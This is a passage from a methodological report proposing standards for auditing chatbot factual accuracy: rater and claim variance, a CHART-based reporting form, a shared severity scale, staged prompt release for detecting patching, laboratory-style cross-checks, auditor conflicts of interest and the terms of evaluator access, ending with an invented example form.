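| Twice as many repeats | 0.0067 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 9.3 points |
| Twice as many raters | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 9.3 points |

For an audit of this size, about the same as either Pravda audit, extra claims help far more than anything else. In a larger audit, extra raters can help more. With 150 claims and two raters, the standard error is 4.5 points. Doubling the claims again would reduce it to 4.1 points, while doubling the raters would reduce it to 3.8. With two raters, it could never fall below 3.5 points, however many claims the auditor tested.

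An auditor can estimate the components from a pilot of perhaps 20 claims, with three repeats and at least three raters, although a few raters give only a rough idea of how much strictness varies. If the same raters grade every chatbot, their strictness largely cancels out when the auditor ranks the chatbots, so the money is better spent on more claims. Strictness still matters when the auditor compares a failure rate with another team's.

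## A standard for audits that can be compared

NewsGuard and its critics could have avoided most of the guesswork about their Pravda audits by publishing the same details, sharing a few prompts and grading some of each other's answers. No common standard calls for this. Such a standard could have three levels, which an auditor can adopt one at a time. The table's rough cost estimates assume an audit of 1,200 answers that take ten minutes each to grade, or 200 hours in all.

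| Level | What the auditor does | Extra work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Publishes the method, results and interests on a standard form, and has a second rater grade a fifth of the answers | 60 hours, including 40 for the second rater | A reporting guideline for health studies covers most of the form |
| Common parts | Adds an anchor set of 50 prompts, uses a shared severity scale, and separates ordinary use from stress tests | 25 hours | Guidance from AI institutes covers part of this; the anchor set and the scale are proposals |
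| Cross-checks | Grades the same 100 transcripts as other auditors, twice a year | 45 hours a year | Proficiency tests for laboratories |

### What to report

Health researchers have already agreed on what a study of chatbots should report. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% gave key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. They then invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, research methodologists and patients, to rate possible checklist items, and 531 took part. A panel of 48 settled the final list, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which has 12 items and 39 subitems.

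Most of CHART would suit an accuracy audit of any subject. The right-hand column of the next table lists proposed additions.

| Element | What CHART covers | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Aims and outcomes | One sentence that names the chatbots, users, unit, definition of failure and date |
| Sampling frame | Sources of the prompts | The size of the frame and how the auditor drew from it |
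| Prompts | Full prompts and who wrote them | A release date for any that the auditor holds back |
| Settings and dates | Version, route of access, day, city and country | Whether web search was on |
| Rubric | The grading process | The full text, with the severity threshold |
| Answer key | The reference standard | A date for each entry |
| Raters | Their number and background, and whether they knew which chatbot they were grading | A table of agreements and disagreements |
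| Non-response | A count of missing or invalid answers | Separate counts of refusals and technical faults for each chatbot |
| Uncertainty | Statistical methods | Intervals that allow for clustering |
| Interests | Funding and conflicts of interest | Whether any tested company is a customer |

The additions matter because a researcher could complete every CHART item without reporting how often the raters agreed or how wide the margin of error was. NIST has published statistical models for estimating the margin of error when answers are grouped, and the clustered bootstrap described earlier is a simpler alternative.

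The form should also give results for each chatbot. NewsGuard has usually published only combined scores, arguing that naming the worst performer would distract from weaknesses that all chatbots share. That choice is reasonable, but it makes audits much harder to compare. For example, nobody could compare the two Pravda audits on only the four chatbots they had in common.

Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a guideline for reporting, not a tool for judging quality, so an audit with a complete form can still be bad. An auditor could perfectly document a badly chosen set of questions, but readers would at least be able to see the problem.

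Getting auditors to use the form may be harder than writing it. Six journals published CHART at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines. Journals can refuse a study submitted without a checklist, but newsrooms and companies publish their own audits, so nobody can refuse them. Funders could require the form, and journalists could ask for it before repeating a headline percentage.

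### Where official guidance stands

Government guidance on testing AI is voluntary, and some of it is still in draft. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to choose, run and report software-graded tests. Guidance published in July still cites it as a draft. In November NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help.

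The NIST centre behind these documents has changed its name. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in January, but *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The July guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, and this is its first best practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, keep full logs, record the model version and check grader models' scores against people's. It doesn't cover how to write new tests or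 interpret results, the two tasks that give accuracy auditors the most trouble.

### Shared prompts and a shared scale

One objection to any standard is that different audits find different faults. The EBU found that Gemini credited broadcasters for information they hadn't supplied, and Saturn found missing deadlines. Neither would have found the other's problem, so a standard that made every auditor ask the same questions would lose discoveries like these.

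Under the international network's guidance, evaluators should always grade answers comparably, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on their purpose. Accuracy auditors could likewise keep their own questions and share a severity scale. The main dividing line in the proposed scale below, between grades 1 and 2, follows the EBU's threshold for a significant issue.

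| Grade | Meaning | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No error | – |
| 1, minor | Wouldn't change what the user concludes or does | The wrong date for the announcement of an election |
| 2, material | Leaves the user with a false belief about what they asked | ChatGPT's claim about 25 of 219 weather events |
| 3, harmful | Could cost the user money, health, a legal right or a vote | The wrong closing time for polling stations |

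An answer gets the grade of its worst flaw and fails at grade 2 or 3. Raters also note whether that flaw is a false statement or an omission, so that readers can separate wrong answers from incomplete ones. Auditors don't grade non-responses and sourcing problems on this scale, but report a separate rate for each. They can still add other criteria and publish a different headline figure, as long as the common figure appears beside it.

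Auditors should report results from ordinary use and stress tests separately and never average them. A stress test uses leading or malign prompts, or questions chosen because chatbots are likely to get them wrong. The network's document treats such adversarial testing as a different kind of evaluation and leaves it out.

The anchor set shows how far two auditors' results differ for reasons other than their prompts. In an invented example, auditor A reports a failure rate of 24% and auditor B reports 8%. Both also put the same 50 anchor prompts to the same four chatbots in the same week. A fails 30 of its 200 answers (15%) and B fails 20 of its 200 (10%). Because the prompts were identical, the 5-point difference must come from settings, grading or chance. If the same difference applies to the auditors' other prompts, it explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap between their reported rates,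 and the choice of prompts explains most of the rest.

Fifty prompts are enough to detect only large differences. If A and B disagreed on 22 of the 200 anchor answers, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 4.5 points, or more after allowing for clustering.

### Published prompts and patches

Companies can fix the answers to published prompts without improving anything else. Bing's summaries disappeared for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses. Developers may also train new models on published prompts and answers, even by accident.

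Keeping prompts secret reduces this risk, as the network notes in its guidance. NIST set a precedent in July 2026, when it set out a programme that tests volunteered AI models in a "sequestered" environment, on data their developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). But if prompts stayed secret permanently, readers couldn't find out why a failure rate was high, which was the problem NewsGuard's critics had.

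A compromise is to publish half the prompts with the results and the other half six months later, then replace them all. The auditor should split the prompts at random so that the halves are about equally hard. The auditor can also publish a hash of the full list on the day testing starts. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Once all the prompts are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the original ones.

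Auditors can also use the two halves to detect patching. Suppose a chatbot fails 14 of 100 public prompts and 14 of 100 secret ones in the first round. Three months later, it fails only 4 of the public prompts but still fails 14 of the secret ones. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the company has probably fixed the published questions and little else.

Test prompts can only be partly secret, because an auditor who types one into a chatbot sends it to the company. The company would find it hard to pick out from a huge number of other messages if the auditor uses ordinary accounts and shares the failures only after the test is over. Secrecy matters less for prompts about breaking news, which soon go out of date, so the auditor might as well publish them straight away, as Full Fact did with its benchmark questions.

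### Grading the same transcripts

Chemists have long had to deal with laboratories that get different results from the same sample. Two international standards describe what to do about it. In the studies that ISO 5725 describes, several laboratories measure identical samples several times with the same method. The variation within one laboratory is called repeatability, and the variation across laboratories is called reproducibility:

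reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + variance between laboratories

ISO/IEC 17043 covers proficiency tests, which check the laboratory rather than the method. An organiser sends every laboratory the same material, the laboratories report their measurements, and the organiser compares each with a reference value. The standard requires the organiser to be competent and impartial and to make sure that every laboratory receives equivalent material.

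Neither standard was written for chatbots, but both ideas apply to them if transcripts replace samples. Suppose that failure rates typically move by 2 percentage points when auditors regrade the same transcripts a month later, and typically vary by 4 points between auditors. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. Two auditors who grade the same answers would differ by up to about 12 points 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × 4.5). Grading alone could explain a smaller gap between two published audits, so readers would know not to make much of it.

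To check individual auditors, the organiser can first ask a panel of experts to grade the transcripts. Each auditor can then receive a z-score, as laboratories often do. The score is the auditor's failure rate minus the panel's, divided by the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action. In this invented round, the panel fails 20 of 100 answers and the acceptable spread is 4 percentage points.

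| Auditor | Answers failed | Real failures caught, out of 20 | Sound answers failed, out of 80 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 18 | 1 | −0.25 |
| B | 21 | 13 | 8 | 0.25 |
| C | 34 | 20 | 14 | 3.5 |

C is much stricter than the panel and should review its severity threshold. B has a bigger problem. It missed seven failures and wrongly failed eight sound answers, but these errors nearly cancel out in its z-score. The organiser should therefore publish the middle columns as well as the z-score.

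Unlike a measurement of lead in water, the panel's verdict on a text may be debatable. Scores should therefore use only answers on which the experts agreed independently, and the organiser can report the rest separately to show how much room for judgement the rubric leaves. The transcripts also need dates and saved copies of the relevant sources, since an answer that is correct in March may be wrong by September.

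### Keeping the standard affordable and current

A newsroom with two spare journalists may not have time to do all this. The international network acknowledges that which practices evaluators with few resources should put first is an open question. For accuracy audits, the first priority is probably to publish the prompts, answers and grades, which takes little time and lets other people do the rest of the checking. The next is second grading. Two small auditors could each grade 50 of the other's answers, which would take each of them about eight hours at ten minutes an answer and give both an outside check.

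The cross-checks need an organiser, perhaps a university or a fact-checkers' association. Having three experts each grade 100 transcripts takes about 50 hours a round, or five hours for each of ten participating auditors. The table's figure of 45 hours a year includes this time. If grading took an hour an answer, everything but the paperwork would take six times as long.

A standard could also keep a poor measure in use, because auditors with years of results on one scale have a reason to stay with it even if a better one appears. To allow for change, CHART's developers planned for a steering group to meet every six months until 2026 to look for developments, and they planned to review the update schedule by the end of that year. They require 90% agreement among a smaller panel to change an item, which prevents constant revision but could let a handful of people block an improvement.

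A numbered version with an expiry date would be safer, because the standard would lapse unless auditors renewed it. Whenever the scale or anchor set changes, auditors should use the old and new versions side by side for one round, so that readers can tell a change in the chatbots from a change in the measure. Public consultation also helps. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, researchers pointed NIST to their findings on the reliability of AI agents, which a test of average accuracy can easily miss.

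### Auditors with something to gain

Few accuracy auditors are completely disinterested. The broadcasters in the EBU study graded how chatbots used their own journalism. They compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU says media organisations need fair and accurate representation to protect their brands. But nobody is better placed than a broadcaster to notice that a chatbot has misquoted its article. The sensible remedy is to keep broadcasters as raters and have a different organisation grade a random share of the same answers.

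Companies that sell evaluation or data can have conflicting interests. NewsGuard's licences look more valuable if chatbots in general repeat many falsehoods, but NewsGuard also has a reason not to embarrass a developer that is, or might become, a customer. Saturn gains if general-purpose chatbots do badly on financial questions. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, but readers can allow for them only if the form names the customers among the tested companies and gives each chatbot's score.

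A cross-check can show whether an interest has affected the grades, which disclosure alone cannot do. If a company with a commercial interest gives anonymous transcripts the same grades as other graders do, there is little reason to suspect its grading. It could still have chosen unusually hard questions, which is why auditors also report the sampling frame on the form.

### What access should cost an auditor

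Anyone can audit a public chatbot without permission, as most of the auditors discussed so far did. Developers could still provide useful information, such as how often people ask about elections, which hidden instructions the app adds, and whether the model changed during the test. But a company may want some control over the results in return.

Recent agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators offer examples of possible terms, although they concern safety, not factual accuracy. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic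 can't veto what the METR staff publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

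A right to publish is worth less if the evidence stays private. Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version and calculated from one indicator that the factor was 1.97. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

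People also disagree about whether evaluators should work inside a company. Full Fact agrees with Microsoft AI's chief executive that auditors can't be embedded in the companies. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices but remain METR's employees, so whether they meet that test depends on what "embedded" means.

An accuracy auditor has a stronger bargaining position than a safety evaluator because it can do most of its work without the company's help. It should accept that help only if it can publish without approval, mark every redaction, and limit any delay to a fixed period, such as 30 days. The company can point out factual mistakes before publication but shouldn't see the prompts before the test. The auditor should keep collecting answers through ordinary accounts, since a company could give better service to an account it knows belongs to an auditor.

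### A completed reporting form

Everything in this example is invented, including the city and the auditor.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor and title | Marlow Bay Civic Trust, *Can chatbots help you vote?* |
| Target quantity | Share of answers with a material or harmful flaw when residents ask three free chatbots about voting in the city election, 5–9 October 2026 |
| Unit | Whole answer; 9 claims on average |
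| Sampling frame | 2,300 questions that residents put to the city election office in the past year; random sample of 180 |
| Ordinary use | 180 neutral prompts, each asked twice; 1,080 answers |
| Stress test | 40 false claims about the election, one leading prompt each; 120 answers |
| Settings | Free web apps, search on, English, new accounts, new conversation each time, Marlow Bay |
| Rubric | Common severity scale, version 1; grades 2 and 3 fail |
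| Answer key | Election office rules as of 1 October; one entry corrected on 12 October, which changed four grades |
| Raters | Four, who didn't know which chatbot they were grading; a third rater settled disputes |
| Agreement | 240 answers graded twice: both raters failed 22, only the first failed 6, only the second failed 8, neither failed 204; kappa 0.73; agreement on failures 76% |
| Omissions | Main flaw in 38 of the 119 failures in ordinary use |
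| Anchor set | 21 of 150 answers failed (14%); four other auditors that week reported 11% to 16% |
| Latest cross-check | September 2026: caught 18 of 20 failures, wrongly failed 4 of 80 sound answers; z-score 0.5 |
| Release | Half the prompts, with answers and grades, now; the rest on 1 May 2027; hash published on 2 October |
| Contact with companies | Failed answers sent on 16 October, after testing ended |
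| Funding and interests | City grant; the city's election office also supplied the answer key; no income from chatbot companies |
| Main limitation | People who contact the election office may ask harder questions than people who use chatbots |

| Chatbot | Failures, ordinary use | Non-responses, ordinary use | Failures, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 360: 10% (7% to 15%) | 9 of 360 | 8 of 40: 20% (10% to 35%) |
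| B | 54 of 360: 15% (11% to 20%) | 4 of 360 | 14 of 40: 35% (22% to 50%) |
| C | 29 of 360: 8% (5% to 13%) | 43 of 360 | 6 of 40: 15% (7% to 29%) |

*Brackets show 95% intervals. Those for ordinary use allow for a correlation of 0.7 between the two answers to each prompt.*
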